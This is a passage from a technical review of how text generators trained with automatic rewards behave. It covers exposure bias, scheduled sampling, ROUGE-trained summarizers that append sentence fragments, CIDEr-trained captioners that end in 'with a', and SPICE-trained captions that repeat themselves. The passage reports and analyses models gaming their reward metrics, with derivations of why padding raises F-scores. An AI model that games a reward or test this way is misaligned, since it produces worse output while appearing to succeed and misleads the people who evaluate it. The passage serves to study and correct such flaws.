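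But no real model matches human writing exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, showed that error can again grow with sequence length when none of the available models matches the expert. They constructed cases where the best available model is at a squared distance of $\eta^2$ from the expert, but maximum-likelihood training picks one whose squared distance grows like $\eta^2 T$ until it reaches a constant. They also proved that any training objective that adds up losses over tokens has this problem in the worst case. That includes the objectives of online imitation learning, the standard remedy, in which the expert corrects the learner's own attempts. Their results therefore support the worry that errors compound in imperfect models, but they also limit how much this remedy can help.

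### Measuring the damage

Worst cases don't show how much exposure bias harms real text generators. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it continue prefixes written either by people or by the model itself. All the prefixes began with a 20-word human prompt. If exposure bias is serious, the model should do much better after human text, and the gap should widen as the prefix gets longer.

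Neither happened. BLEU was nearly the same after human text as after the model's own text, with a human-to-model ratio between 0.998 and 1.003 for prefixes of 20 to 60 words. Paid raters also scored the continuations from 0 to 5. After 60-word prefixes, average quality was 3.61 for human prefixes and 3.59 for the model's own, while average consistency with the context was 3.93 for human prefixes and 3.80 for the model's own. The consistency gap was almost the same at 20 words, and part of it is unavoidable because it is harder to be consistent with worse text.

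He and colleagues then shuffled the words of the human prefixes. This raised the BLEU ratio to between 1.06 and 1.10, so the test can detect a bad enough prefix. But when the model kept writing after a shuffled prefix, its later text improved, which they called self-recovery. In the copying example, by contrast, the model can recover only by making another mistake.

One limitation of the test, which He and colleagues point out, is that a model that ignores its prefix altogether would pass. They also generated text mostly by sampling and used fairly short prefixes.

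In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) studied longer texts and reached the opposite conclusion. They used the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 117 million parameters, to continue 50-token prompts from Wikipedia to a total length of up to 512 tokens. A copy of GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia served as the expert. At each position, they measured how much the two models' next-token predictions differed, both on human text and on text generated by GPT-2. The excess error is the percentage by which the total difference on generated text exceeds the total expected from the average difference per token on human text.

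| Decoding method | Excess error | Four-token sequences that are repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 61% | 90% |
| Beam search, 5 sequences | 70% | 81% |
| Sampling | 39% | 19% |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 25% | 16% |

The total error grew almost quadratically with length. Perplexity, the standard measure of how well a language model predicts human text, did not capture this growth. Its logarithm correlated at 0.9997 with the error per token on human text but at only 0.40 with the error per token on generated text.

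However, the error is far below the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound, even though it grows "almost quadratically". An excess of 61 percent means 1.61 times the error expected without compounding, while the bound would allow a factor of about 500 for texts of about 500 tokens. The expert is also a weak point, because a slightly retrained GPT-2 may not reliably predict what a person would write after a passage of GPT-2's repetitive text.

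Arora and colleagues take the table as evidence that accumulated error causes repetitive text. They reason that the decoding method does not affect the error rate on human text, so the differences must come from accumulation. But the decoding method also directly determines which tokens appear, and greedy decoding may loop simply because the model gives repetition a high probability. Whatever the cause, switching from greedy decoding to sampling at a temperature of 1.2 removed more than half of the excess error without retraining.

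### Hallucinated translations

The best evidence that exposure bias does practical harm comes from translation systems working on unfamiliar material. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained a German–English system on medical texts and tested it on computing, law, the Koran and film subtitles. It translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it". Two German speakers counted hallucinations, translations that were at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source.

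| Training | Hallucinations on unfamiliar texts | BLEU on unfamiliar texts | BLEU on medical texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 35% | 9.7 | 58.3 |
| Followed by minimum risk training | 29% | 10.2 | 58.4 |
| Maximum likelihood with label smoothing | 33% | 11.2 | 58.9 |
| Followed by minimum risk training | 26% | 12.0 | 58.8 |

Label smoothing trains the model to assign a little probability to tokens other than the reference token. On medical texts, the maximum-likelihood systems hallucinated in only 1 or 2 percent of cases, and minimum risk training made no difference to BLEU.

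To study how hallucinations develop, Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities that the system assigned to each token of the correct translation with those for a random medical sentence of the same length. On unfamiliar texts, the maximum-likelihood system assigned clearly higher probabilities to the correct translation only for the first few tokens. After that, the random sentence was about as probable because its words followed well from one another. A system that starts a stock medical sentence therefore incurs almost no penalty for finishing it. Minimum risk training widened the gap between the probabilities of the correct translation and the random sentence.

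This also helps explain why translations can get worse when beam search keeps more candidates. A hallucination that starts with a low score is more likely to stay in a large beam and end up with the highest score. As the beam grew from 1 to 50, hallucinations rose from 27 to 39 percent with label smoothing and from 24 to 32 percent after minimum risk training. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Kiegeland and Kreutzer, 2021) found that REINFORCE also made large beams less harmful.

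Wang and Sennrich did not separate the effect of training on the system's own translations from the effect of the reward. Minimum risk training introduced both at once, with BLEU as the reward. A translation unrelated to the source gets a very low BLEU score, so the drop in hallucinations might have come from that penalty.

### Scheduled sampling

Imitation learning has its own remedy for compounding mistakes. In 2011 Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which works like this:

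1. Train a model on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the model act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain, and repeat.

This reduces the bound from $T^2\varepsilon$ to about $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most mistakes that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to the length. But $u$ can be as large as $T$ when the expert cannot recover from a single mistake, and then the bound does not improve.

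DAgger needs an expert who can say what comes next after any prefix, however odd. Ranzato and colleagues noted that computing the best next word after whatever the model has written is generally infeasible. The reference shows only how one correct text continues.

Scheduled sampling, which Ranzato and colleagues call Data as Demonstrator, keeps each reference word in the prefix with probability $k$ and otherwise replaces it with a word that the model predicted. The target is always the next word of the reference. Training starts at $k = 1$, which is ordinary maximum likelihood, and $k$ then falls.

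The targets, however, no longer fit the prefixes. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the reference is "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk", the next target is the fifth word of the reference, "walk", and the model learns to write "I took a walk walk".

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that this is a fault in the objective itself. He considered texts of two words, with $P$ as the true distribution and $Q$ as the model's. Scheduled sampling then minimizes

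$$\text{KL}[P_1 \| Q_1] + k\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_1} \text{KL}[P_{2|z} \| Q_{2|z}] + (1 - k)\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q_1} \text{KL}[P_2 \| Q_{2|z}]$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when its two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The first two terms are zero when the model is correct. The third compares the model's prediction after the word $z$ with $P_2$, the distribution of second words regardless of the first word.

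Suppose half the texts are "New York" and half are "Los Angeles". Given enough data, maximum likelihood learns this distribution perfectly. With $k = 0$, scheduled sampling teaches the model that "York" and "Angeles" are equally likely after "New". With $k = 0.5$, the best solution gives "York" a probability of 0.75 after "New", so a quarter of the output is "New Angeles" or "Los York". More data does not fix this, so the method is statistically inconsistent. In the extreme, the model learns which words are common at each position and ignores what it has written so far, so its earlier mistakes don't affect later words.

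Scheduled sampling had nevertheless contributed to a winning entry in the 2015 COCO captioning challenge. Huszár guessed that it worked there because training had stopped before the flaw took full effect. Another likely reason is that the image or source sentence already determines much of what the text should say, so the faulty targets do less harm.

### The model's own words or the metric?

Ranzato and colleagues compared four methods on three tasks. Scheduled sampling trains partly on the model's own words but without a metric reward. MIXER, their gradual version of REINFORCE, uses both the model's own words and a metric reward, so the comparison gives a rough idea of how much each contributes. All scores are for greedy decoding.

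| Task and metric | Maximum likelihood | Scheduled sampling | End-to-end backpropagation | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 17.77 | 20.73 |
| Captioning, BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 26.42 | 29.16 |
| Headline writing, ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 12.78 | 16.22 |

In translation, scheduled sampling achieved 80 percent of MIXER's gain without using BLEU in training. In captioning it achieved about a quarter, and in headline writing it lowered the score, while MIXER raised it by 3.2 points. Headlines averaged about 10 words and the English translations 17.5, so these results fit the idea that exposure bias matters more in longer texts, but three tasks with different models and metrics are not enough to establish it.

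A second comparison keeps the training method fixed and changes only the reward. Ranzato and colleagues trained MIXER to write headlines with ROUGE-2 as the reward in one case and BLEU in the other:

| Headline training | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 13.01 | 8.16 |
| MIXER, rewarded with ROUGE-2 | 16.22 | 5.80 |
| MIXER, rewarded with BLEU | 15.1 | 9.32 |

Both MIXER models trained on their own output, but only the one rewarded for BLEU beat maximum likelihood on both BLEU and ROUGE-2. The one rewarded for ROUGE-2 lost more than a quarter of its BLEU score. If training on their own output were what improved the text, both models should have improved on both metrics. The version of ROUGE-2 used here measured only recall, so longer headlines would raise it and could lower BLEU's precision. The BLEU model's gains could reflect less exposure bias or just the fact that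 both metrics count matching word pairs.

### Training on the model's own output without a reward

End-to-end backpropagation (fourth column of the first table) replaces the reference word at each step with a weighted mixture of the network's $k$ most probable words. The mixture changes smoothly with the parameters, so ordinary gradient training works. The method barely improved results in translation and worsened them in the other two tasks. *Alleviate Exposure Bias in Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2021) later let the number of words in the mixture vary with the context and reported gains in BLEU and ROUGE-2, again without reinforcement learning.

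Huszár thought the real problem was the likelihood objective. Maximum likelihood minimizes $\text{KL}[P \| Q]$, which heavily penalizes a model for giving too little probability to something people write, but only lightly for producing things that nobody would. For realistic text he preferred the reverse:

$$\text{KL}[Q \| P] = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q} \log P(y) + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q} \log Q(y)$$

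Here the model generates the text $y$. The first term favours text that humans would be likely to write, and the second favours variety. In reinforcement learning terms, $\log P(y)$ is the reward. Since nobody can compute $P(y)$ for human writing, Huszár proposed an approximation using adversarial training, where a second network learns to tell real text from generated text. *Professor Forcing* (2016) accepted his criticism of scheduled sampling and used an adversarial method to make a network behave similarly during training and generation.

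Adversarial training also showed that removing exposure bias does not guarantee good text. He and colleagues applied their prefix test to ScratchGAN, an adversarial model trained without reference prefixes. The model mostly did better with its own prefixes than with real ones, but its text was still worse than a maximum-likelihood model's.

Large language models have since made Huszár's preferred objective practical in one important case. In on-policy distillation, a smaller "student" model writes a text, and a larger "teacher" model computes its own next-token probabilities after every prefix the student has produced. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. A common version minimizes

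$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{student}}} \sum_t \text{KL}\big[p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid y_{1:t-1}, x)\, \big\|\, p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid y_{1:t-1}, x)\big]$$

By the chain rule, this sum equals $\text{KL}[Q \| P]$ over whole texts, where $P$ is the teacher's distribution. The teacher serves as DAgger's expert because it can continue any prefix, including a bad one. The student gets a correction at every token instead of one score at the end. Training requires no metric or reference text.

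The student can at best become like the teacher. Rohatgi and colleagues describe training a weak student on a powerful teacher as a typical case where no available model matches the expert. Their worst-case length factor applies to token-by-token losses even when these are computed on the student's own text.

Exposure bias is therefore a reason to train on a model's own output when the inputs will differ from the training data, and perhaps when the texts are long. It does not justify choosing BLEU or ROUGE as the reward, or using a metric at all. Scheduled sampling did not help in headline writing, so MIXER is justified there only if headlines with higher ROUGE-2 scores are better headlines.

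## Summaries trained on ROUGE

When Ranzato and colleagues trained a model to write headlines using ROUGE-2, its BLEU score dropped, an early sign that a higher ROUGE score might not mean better text. They took the drop as a reason to train on the metric used in the final test, and they did not ask people to rate the headlines. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) does report human ratings of summaries, and the model with the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores got the lowest ratings.

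### Three models and their readers

Paulus and colleagues, at Salesforce Research, used the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, which has about 287,000 news articles for training and 11,490 for testing. The reference summaries are the bullet-point highlights that the news sites published with each article. The articles averaged 632 tokens after trimming. The summaries averaged 53 tokens, about five times the length of the earlier headlines.

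At this length, models tended to repeat themselves. The new model therefore kept track of what it had already written, and at test time it could not produce the same three-word sequence twice. Paulus and colleagues first trained it with maximum likelihood, using scheduled sampling for a quarter of the tokens. They then trained one version with self-critical training on ROUGE-L alone and another with a mixture of that and maximum likelihood.

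The human evaluation used 100 randomly chosen test articles. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw each article, the reference summary and the models' summaries side by side, without knowing which was which. Five people scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it is) and relevance (how well it captures the important parts of the article).

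| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Paulus and colleagues gave no margins of error. Kryściński, Xiong and colleagues (2018), a team that included Paulus, later used the same design in *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* and reported margins of just under 0.2 points for each model. If the earlier study's margins were similar, the fall in readability from 6.76 to 4.18 is much larger than chance might produce, but the mixed model's lead over maximum likelihood is only slightly larger.

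The ROUGE-2 scores were a hint of the problem. The reward-only model scored well above the mixed model on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, but slightly below it on ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of adjacent words.

### Why fragments scored well

One test article was about the racing driver Jenson Button, who missed the Bahrain Grand Prix because his car failed. The reward-only model's summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the maximum likelihood model's summary and 44.00 for the mixed model's. The reward-only summary opens with two readable sentences about the missed race, then breaks into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and ends with "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ."

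A count of matching words shows where the score came from:

| Part of the summary | Words | Matching words | ROUGE-1 up to this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opening sentences | 27 | 13 | 30 |
| Everything after them | 24 | 15 | 51 |

Paulus and colleagues scored a version with names and numbers replaced, so their total differs slightly. The readable part alone would have scored well below the maximum-likelihood summary.

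The F-score makes such additions profitable. If $M$ words match, the output has $c$ words and the reference $m$, then

$$F = \frac{2M}{c + m}$$

Suppose the model appends $k$ more words, of which $j$ match. The new score is $2(M + j)/(c + m + k)$, which is higher than the old one whenever

$$\frac{j}{k} > \frac{F}{2}$$

When a summary's ROUGE score is 0.40, adding words raises the score if more than one in five of them match the reference summary. Names from the article and words like "of" and "and" often match more often than that, and they count just as much in an unfinished sentence as in a complete one.

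The actual reward, ROUGE-L, requires matching words to be in the same order but allows gaps. The usual version for longer summaries, which Pasunuru and Bansal (2018) set out in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, compares each reference sentence with every output sentence and pools the matches. One sentence in the Button reference reports that Hamilton had out-qualified and finished ahead of Rosberg at every race. The fragments "Button has out-qualified", "Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain" and "Lewis Hamilton has" together match 10 of its 17 words, and "The race" and "And" add two more. Joining the fragments into a proper sentence would not produce any more matches. ROUGE-L also does not penalize the output for crediting Button with Hamilton's results.

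Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward. The resulting summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence. If the reward was an F-score, the inequality may explain this. ROUGE-2 scores were about 0.15, so adding text would raise the score if more than about 8 percent of the added word pairs matched the reference summary.

### The mixed loss

Paulus and colleagues expected ROUGE to be a poor guide to readability and a language model to be a better one. Maximum-likelihood training produces a language model, so they kept its loss in the objective:

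$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1 - \gamma) L_{\text{ML}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9984$$

The weights are 0.9984 for the reward loss and 0.0016 for the likelihood loss, a ratio of 624 to 1. This ratio alone doesn't show how much each loss influenced training, because the two are on different scales. Only the reward loss is multiplied by the difference in ROUGE score between the sampled summary and the greedy one. If the two summaries differ by 5 ROUGE points, that factor is 0.05, and the effective ratio falls to about 31 to 1. The reward updates also point in different directions from one sample to the next and partly cancel out, while the likelihood updates always favour the reference summary. Paulus and colleagues did not report the sizes of the two losses, so their relative influence is unknown.

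The mixed loss lowered ROUGE-1 by 1.3 points and raised readability from 4.18 to 7.04. A mixed loss worked less well in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019), which trained a different summarizer on ROUGE-L. ROUGE-1 rose from 42.24 to 45.62, but ROUGE-2 fell from 17.78 to 16.30 and readability fell from 7.07 to 2.14. The summaries often started sensibly and became meaningless as they got longer.

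### Rewards for saliency, entailment and novelty

Pasunuru and Bansal tried to improve the reward. Plain ROUGE gives "Hamilton" and "of" the same weight, so they trained a network to recognize important words, using the answers to reading-comprehension questions as examples, and gave those words more weight in ROUGE-L. They also added a second reward for entailment, the probability that each sentence of the summary follows logically from the reference. They alternated between the two rewards from one batch to the next so that they did not have to choose weights for adding them together.

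The entailment reward could also be exploited, since very short sentences easily got high scores. Pasunuru and Bansal multiplied it by the summary's length divided by the reference's length. This factor has no upper limit, so a summary twice as long as the reference has its entailment score doubled.

ROUGE-1 was 39.41 with maximum likelihood, 39.99 with a ROUGE-L reward and 40.43 with the two new rewards. All the reward-trained models used a mixed loss, with $\gamma$ between 0.9985 and 0.9999, and the reinforcement stage used only 5,000 training examples. Such light training limits how much the rewards can improve or damage the summaries.

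Raters compared 100 of the resulting summaries with those of a maximum-likelihood system that Abigail See and colleagues published in 2017. They preferred the new model 55 to 34 on relevance and 54 to 33 on readability, and called the rest ties. They did not see summaries from the model trained on plain ROUGE-L, so the result does not show that the saliency and entailment rewards caused the preference.

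In 2018, Kryściński and colleagues tried to stop summarizers from copying long passages from the article, which ROUGE did not penalize. They added a reward for three-word sequences that do not occur in the article, weighted 0.1 against 0.9 for ROUGE-L, and built a separate language model into the summarizer. The share of new three-word sequences rose to 37 percent, from 22 percent for the mixed model of 2017. Relevance was about the same as for See's system, but readability was lower, at 6.35 compared with 6.76.

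### Rewarding only the choice of sentences

Chen and Bansal (2018), in *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, kept the reward away from the wording altogether. Their system has two networks, an extractor that picks sentences from the article and a rewriter that shortens and paraphrases each one. Training goes as follows:

1. Pair each reference sentence with the most similar sentence in the article, as measured by ROUGE-L recall.
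2. Train the extractor to pick those article sentences and the rewriter to turn them into the reference sentences, both with maximum likelihood.
3. Freeze the rewriter and train the extractor with reinforcement learning. Each pick earns the ROUGE-L score of the rewritten sentence against the corresponding reference sentence.

The extractor can also stop, and its reward for stopping is the ROUGE-1 score of the whole summary. Surplus sentences receive no reward, so training does not encourage padding.

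Reinforcement learning raised ROUGE-1 from 38.38 to 40.04, and a final step that removed repetitions raised it to 40.88. Three raters compared each of 100 summaries with the output of See's system. They preferred the new system 137 to 120 on relevance and 133 to 128 on readability, with the remaining judgments tied. Differences this small could be due to chance. There is no sign of the damage that word-level rewards had done, but the new reward cannot improve the writing either.

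### Asking questions of the summary

Scialom and colleagues started from the 2017 ratings by Paulus's raters and checked how well various metrics predicted them. ROUGE-1 had a rank correlation of only 0.14 with readability and 0.18 with relevance. They proposed a metric based on the idea that a good summary should let a reader answer questions about the article:

1. Take sentences from the article and blank out a name in each, which makes a fill-in-the-blank question.
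2. Give the questions to a question-answering program that can read only the summary.
3. Score the summary by how well the answers match the missing names, and by the probability that the program assigns to the right answers.

The probability score needs no reference summary. It correlated at 0.33 with readability and 0.31 with relevance, which is weak but better than ROUGE. For the reward, Scialom and colleagues combined both question-answering scores with ROUGE-L. They weighted the three equally in one version and fitted the weights to the 2017 ratings in another, a small step towards rewards learned from human judgments.

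Three English speakers then rated summaries of 50 other articles:

| Reward | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| None (maximum likelihood) | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Combination, equal weights | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| Combination, fitted weights | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Fitted weights, plus training on the test articles without their references | 6.89 | 6.80 |
| Human-written references | 7.27 | 7.40 |

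The combined rewards improved relevance, but none made the summaries more readable than maximum likelihood training did. Equal weights gave ROUGE-L a larger share of the reward than the fitted weights, and readability was a full point lower.

The comparison with the ROUGE-L model may not be a fair test of the rewards. Scialom and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5 for the combined rewards and argued that this showed they did not need likelihood to keep the summaries readable. But a lower $\gamma$ gives likelihood more weight. Its weight relative to the reward is 624 times as large at 0.5 as at 0.9984, the value used in the work they were following. They did not state $\gamma$ for the ROUGE-L model. If it was 0.9984, the combined-reward models' extra likelihood training could account for much of the difference in readability.

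### What a high ROUGE score is worth

Even a system that maximized ROUGE perfectly would not necessarily write like a person, because summaries can score well above the human level without being better written. In *The limits of automatic summarisation according to ROUGE*, Schluter (2017) scored human summaries against other people's summaries of the same news stories. They averaged 39.92 on ROUGE-1 and 9.39 on ROUGE-2. A simple program that could see the reference summaries and picked sentences from the articles to maximize ROUGE-1 scored 50.5 on that metric.

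Schluter also proved that finding the highest-scoring set of sentences is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. In practice, the simple program, which added one sentence at a time, did about as well as an exact search. On short summaries it did slightly better, possibly because the scoring software cut off the program's last sentence at the length limit, while the exact search had to use whole sentences.

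Human summaries score low against each other on ROUGE partly because people disagree about what matters. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, had five people summarize each of 100 news articles and mark the sentences they had relied on. The articles averaged 16.6 sentences, but at least three of the five people agreed on an average of only 0.6 of them. This rose to 1.4 when all five had to answer the same three questions in their summaries. CNN/Daily Mail has one reference per article, so a ROUGE reward trains the model to predict one writer's selection.

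The references also contain errors from automatic collection, such as links to unrelated stories, but these affect only about 0.5 percent of the training set and 4 percent of the test set. A more serious problem is that ROUGE does not measure factual accuracy. In an example from Kryściński and colleagues, a teacher tackled a gunman, but the model's summary said that the teacher had opened fire. Most of the words in such a sentence can still match the reference.

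### ROUGE rewards in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still train summarizers on ROUGE. *LexLattice* (2026) describes a system for several languages that selects whole paragraphs from a document. It learns first by imitating a good selection and then by reinforcement learning, with the mean of three ROUGE F-scores as the reward. For each document, the system samples four selections and uses the leave-one-out baseline of Kool and colleagues. Scores differ systematically between languages, so the system standardizes the reward within each language. The reward affects only the choice of text, as in Chen and Bansal's system, so it cannot break up sentences, except where the word limit cuts off the last paragraph.

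*Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) trains a Llama language model to summarize news articles. It tracks ROUGE-Lsum, the version of ROUGE-L for longer summaries, among the model's reward scores, and also tracks BLEURT, a learned metric.

*Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) replaces word overlap with a hand-designed reward for covering the right topics at the right length. It trains with GRPO and a KL penalty, which limits how far training changes the model, much as the likelihood term did in 2017.

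## Image captions trained on CIDEr and SPICE

A caption in the COCO dataset is about ten words long, so a captioning model has less room to become incoherent than a summarizer that writes 50. Captioning researchers also had a more carefully designed reward. CIDEr compares each caption with about five references and gives rare n-grams more weight, and CIDEr-D, the variant they usually trained on, has safeguards against repetition and padding. Some models trained on CIDEr-D still learned to end their captions mid-phrase. A model trained on SPICE repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

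### Captions that end in "with a"

When Rennie and colleagues introduced self-critical training in 2016, they warned about a detail of the scoring program. If the program leaves out the end-of-sequence token when it computes CIDEr-D, fragments such as "with a" come to dominate the gains. Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, printed several such captions from a model they had trained on CIDEr:

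| Caption | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| a tall building with a clock tower with a | 160.1 |
| a man doing a trick on a skateboard on a | 146.5 |
| a person holding a cell phone in a | 132.4 |

The model's average score was 101.8, so these were some of its better captions by that measure. The caption about the clock tower illustrates why the fragment pays:

1. The last two words create new n-grams, such as "tower with" and "clock tower with a". CIDEr-D clips repeated n-grams, so the second "with a" earns nothing against a reference that has only one, but the longer n-grams are not repeats.
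2. People often go on from the main object with a phrase of this kind, so there is a fair chance that at least one reference contains some of the new n-grams.
3. If a common n-gram such as "with a" matches nothing, it costs little, because CIDEr gives common n-grams low weight.
4. The length penalty is mild. At the usual setting, which the captioning software library *SacreEOS* also uses, two extra words multiply the score by 0.95 if the caption was previously as long as the reference. If it was two words too short, the fragment removes a penalty of the same size.

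The formula shows how few matches are needed. For n-grams of one length, let $A$ and $B$ be the squared lengths of the caption's and the reference's weight vectors and $D$ their dot product, so that the similarity is $s = D/\sqrt{AB}$. Suppose the extra words add new n-grams with a total squared weight of $W$, and a share $f$ of that weight matches the reference. The similarity becomes

$$s' = \frac{D + fW}{\sqrt{(A + W)\,B}}$$

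If the two vectors were equally long to begin with, $s'$ is higher than $s$ whenever

$$f > \frac{s}{2}$$

ROUGE F-scores follow the same rule, but similarities under CIDEr are much lower. A published CIDEr-D score of 130 means an average similarity of 0.13, because the metric multiplies by 10 and researchers multiply again by 100. Before the length penalty, adding words to a caption therefore raises the score on average if about 7 percent of their weight matches the references. An n-gram that occurs in one of five references has a 20 percent match.

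### Counting the end token

The remedy is to count the end token as a word when computing the reward. A caption that stops after "clock tower" then contains the pair "tower" plus end token, which matches any reference ending in "tower". Appending "with a" removes this match and adds n-grams in which the end token follows "a". Almost no reference contains these n-grams, and because CIDEr gives rare n-grams the most weight, they lower the similarity considerably.

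Hu, Cavicchioli and Capotondi (2023), in *A request for clarity over the End of Sequence token*, instead attribute the effect to the weight of the end token itself, which they say is higher than that of function words. But CIDEr gives zero weight to a token that occurs in every reference, so the effect must come from longer n-grams that include the end token.

Hu and colleagues also measured the effect. They trained the same captioning model with and without the end token in the score, from four random starts each:

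| Training | CIDEr-D on the test set | Captions ending in a fragment |
|---|---|---|
| End token counted | 128.9 | none |
| End token left out | 130.9 | 49.6% |
| End token left out, fragments deleted afterwards | 127.3 | none |

The fragments raised the score by 3.6 points. Without them, the captions scored lower than those of the model trained with the end token, so training without the end token had brought no other gain. About 90 percent of the fragments ended in "a". The share of captions with fragments rose during training and levelled off near one half, so a few clean examples in a publication do not prove that a model is free of the problem.

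The reward must include the end-of-sentence token, and so must the table of how many images each n-gram occurs with, which CIDEr uses to set its weights. Hu and colleagues found that the model produced caption fragments if the token was missing from either.

The standard test does not count the end token, so models that produce fragments score higher in published comparisons. Hu and colleagues retrained AoANet, a leading captioning system from 2019, without the token, and its test score rose from 127.6 to 131.0. X-Transformer, a leading system from the following year, scored 131.8 in their runs with the token. They then checked 25 captioning systems published from 2018 to 2022. Twelve counted the end token, eight left it out, and they could not find the code for the other five. At least some of the apparent progress in those years may therefore have come from models producing fragments.

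Their *SacreEOS* library generates a short label that researchers can publish to show how they handled the token. It supports both methods without recommending either, because too many established systems already used each.

### Restricting the next word

Guo and colleagues found bad endings in 46.4 percent of the captions from a plain captioning model and 43.7 percent of those from a model with attention, a mechanism that lets the model focus on different parts of the image for each word. Instead of changing the reward, they limited which words the model could sample during training:

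1. Collect all four-word sequences from the training captions and discard those that occur fewer than five times.
2. At each step, allow only words that complete one of the remaining sequences together with the previous three words.
3. Sample ten captions this way and update the model on the one with the highest reward.

Training captions rarely end in "with a", so the model cannot end a caption there. The constraint also reduced the number of possible next words from more than 9,000 to an average of 56, and training took about half as long. Guo and colleagues later replaced the list of sequences with a small neural language model that rules out improbable words, which worked better.

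| Training | CIDEr, plain model | CIDEr, model with attention |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 89.8 | 95.1 |
| Self-critical | 101.8 | 105.7 |
| Self-critical, fragments deleted afterwards | 96.1 | 100.8 |
| Four-word constraint | 96.7 | 102.0 |
| Language-model constraint | 99.4 | 105.9 |

Fragments accounted for 5.7 of the 12 points that self-critical training had added to the plain model's score. With the fragments deleted, the plain model scored 23.9 on METEOR, a metric that also gives credit for synonyms and related word forms. This was slightly below the 24.2 from maximum likelihood training. The four-word constraint scored only about a point higher on CIDEr than deleting the fragments.

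Ten volunteers compared captions for 200 images from the two attention models, one with the four-word constraint and one with ordinary self-critical training. They preferred the constrained model's caption 400 times and the other model's 251 times, and judged the two about the same 349 times. This clear preference does not show that the constraint is better than deleting the fragments, because the volunteers apparently saw the self-critical captions with the fragments still attached. The margin is smaller than one might expect if nearly 44 percent of the self-critical model's captions broke off mid-phrase. The volunteers may often have cared more about whether a caption described the right things than whether it was complete.

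Guo and colleagues blamed the bad endings on the CIDEr reward and did not mention whether they had counted the end token. The evidence is mixed. They built on a public implementation of self-critical training, and *Medical Image Caption*, a code repository with an early copy of that implementation, passes the end token to the CIDEr-D scorer. Hu and colleagues also found the token in a later version of the implementation. But the rates of 44 to 46 percent are close to what Hu and colleagues got without the token, and Hu and colleagues got no fragments when they included it. A mismatch between the reward and the table of n-gram frequencies could also have caused the endings. In either case the setup was probably at fault, and training on CIDEr-D does not normally produce a rate of 46 percent.

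### Captions trained on SPICE

SPICE had agreed with human judgment far better than any other captioning metric, so Liu and colleagues trained a model with it as the only reward. For a photograph of a fire truck, the model wrote a caption that begins "a red double decker bus on a city street on a street", mentions a bus on the street twice more, and stops mid-phrase at "in front of a bus on". For a picture of people with game controllers, its caption mentions a man in a chair twice and stops at "holding a".

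Liu and colleagues printed four captions from this model, all 30 words long, the limit they had set for test output. The model had apparently stopped ending its captions.

SPICE does not discourage long or repetitive captions. It reduces a caption to a list of objects, attributes and relations, and a repeated phrase adds nothing to the list, so it doesn't lower the score. A phrase with something new in it might match one of the references. Because SPICE is an F-score, a new item raises the score on average if its chance of matching is more than about half the current score, which is about 10 percent at a score of 0.2. CIDEr-D would reduce the score of a caption 20 words longer than its references to almost zero, but SPICE has no length penalty. It also ignores grammar as long as the parser can extract objects, attributes or relations from the sentence.

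SPICE agreed closely with human judgment in Anderson's test, but the test did not reveal this problem because none of the systems in it had learned to write 30-word captions full of repeated streets and buses.

Liu and colleagues' two criteria for a metric are that good captions should score high and that high-scoring captions should be good. SPICE meets only the first. That may be enough for ranking systems trained on something other than SPICE, since they rarely produce bad captions with high scores, but it is not enough for using SPICE as a reward.

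### Adding CIDEr to SPICE

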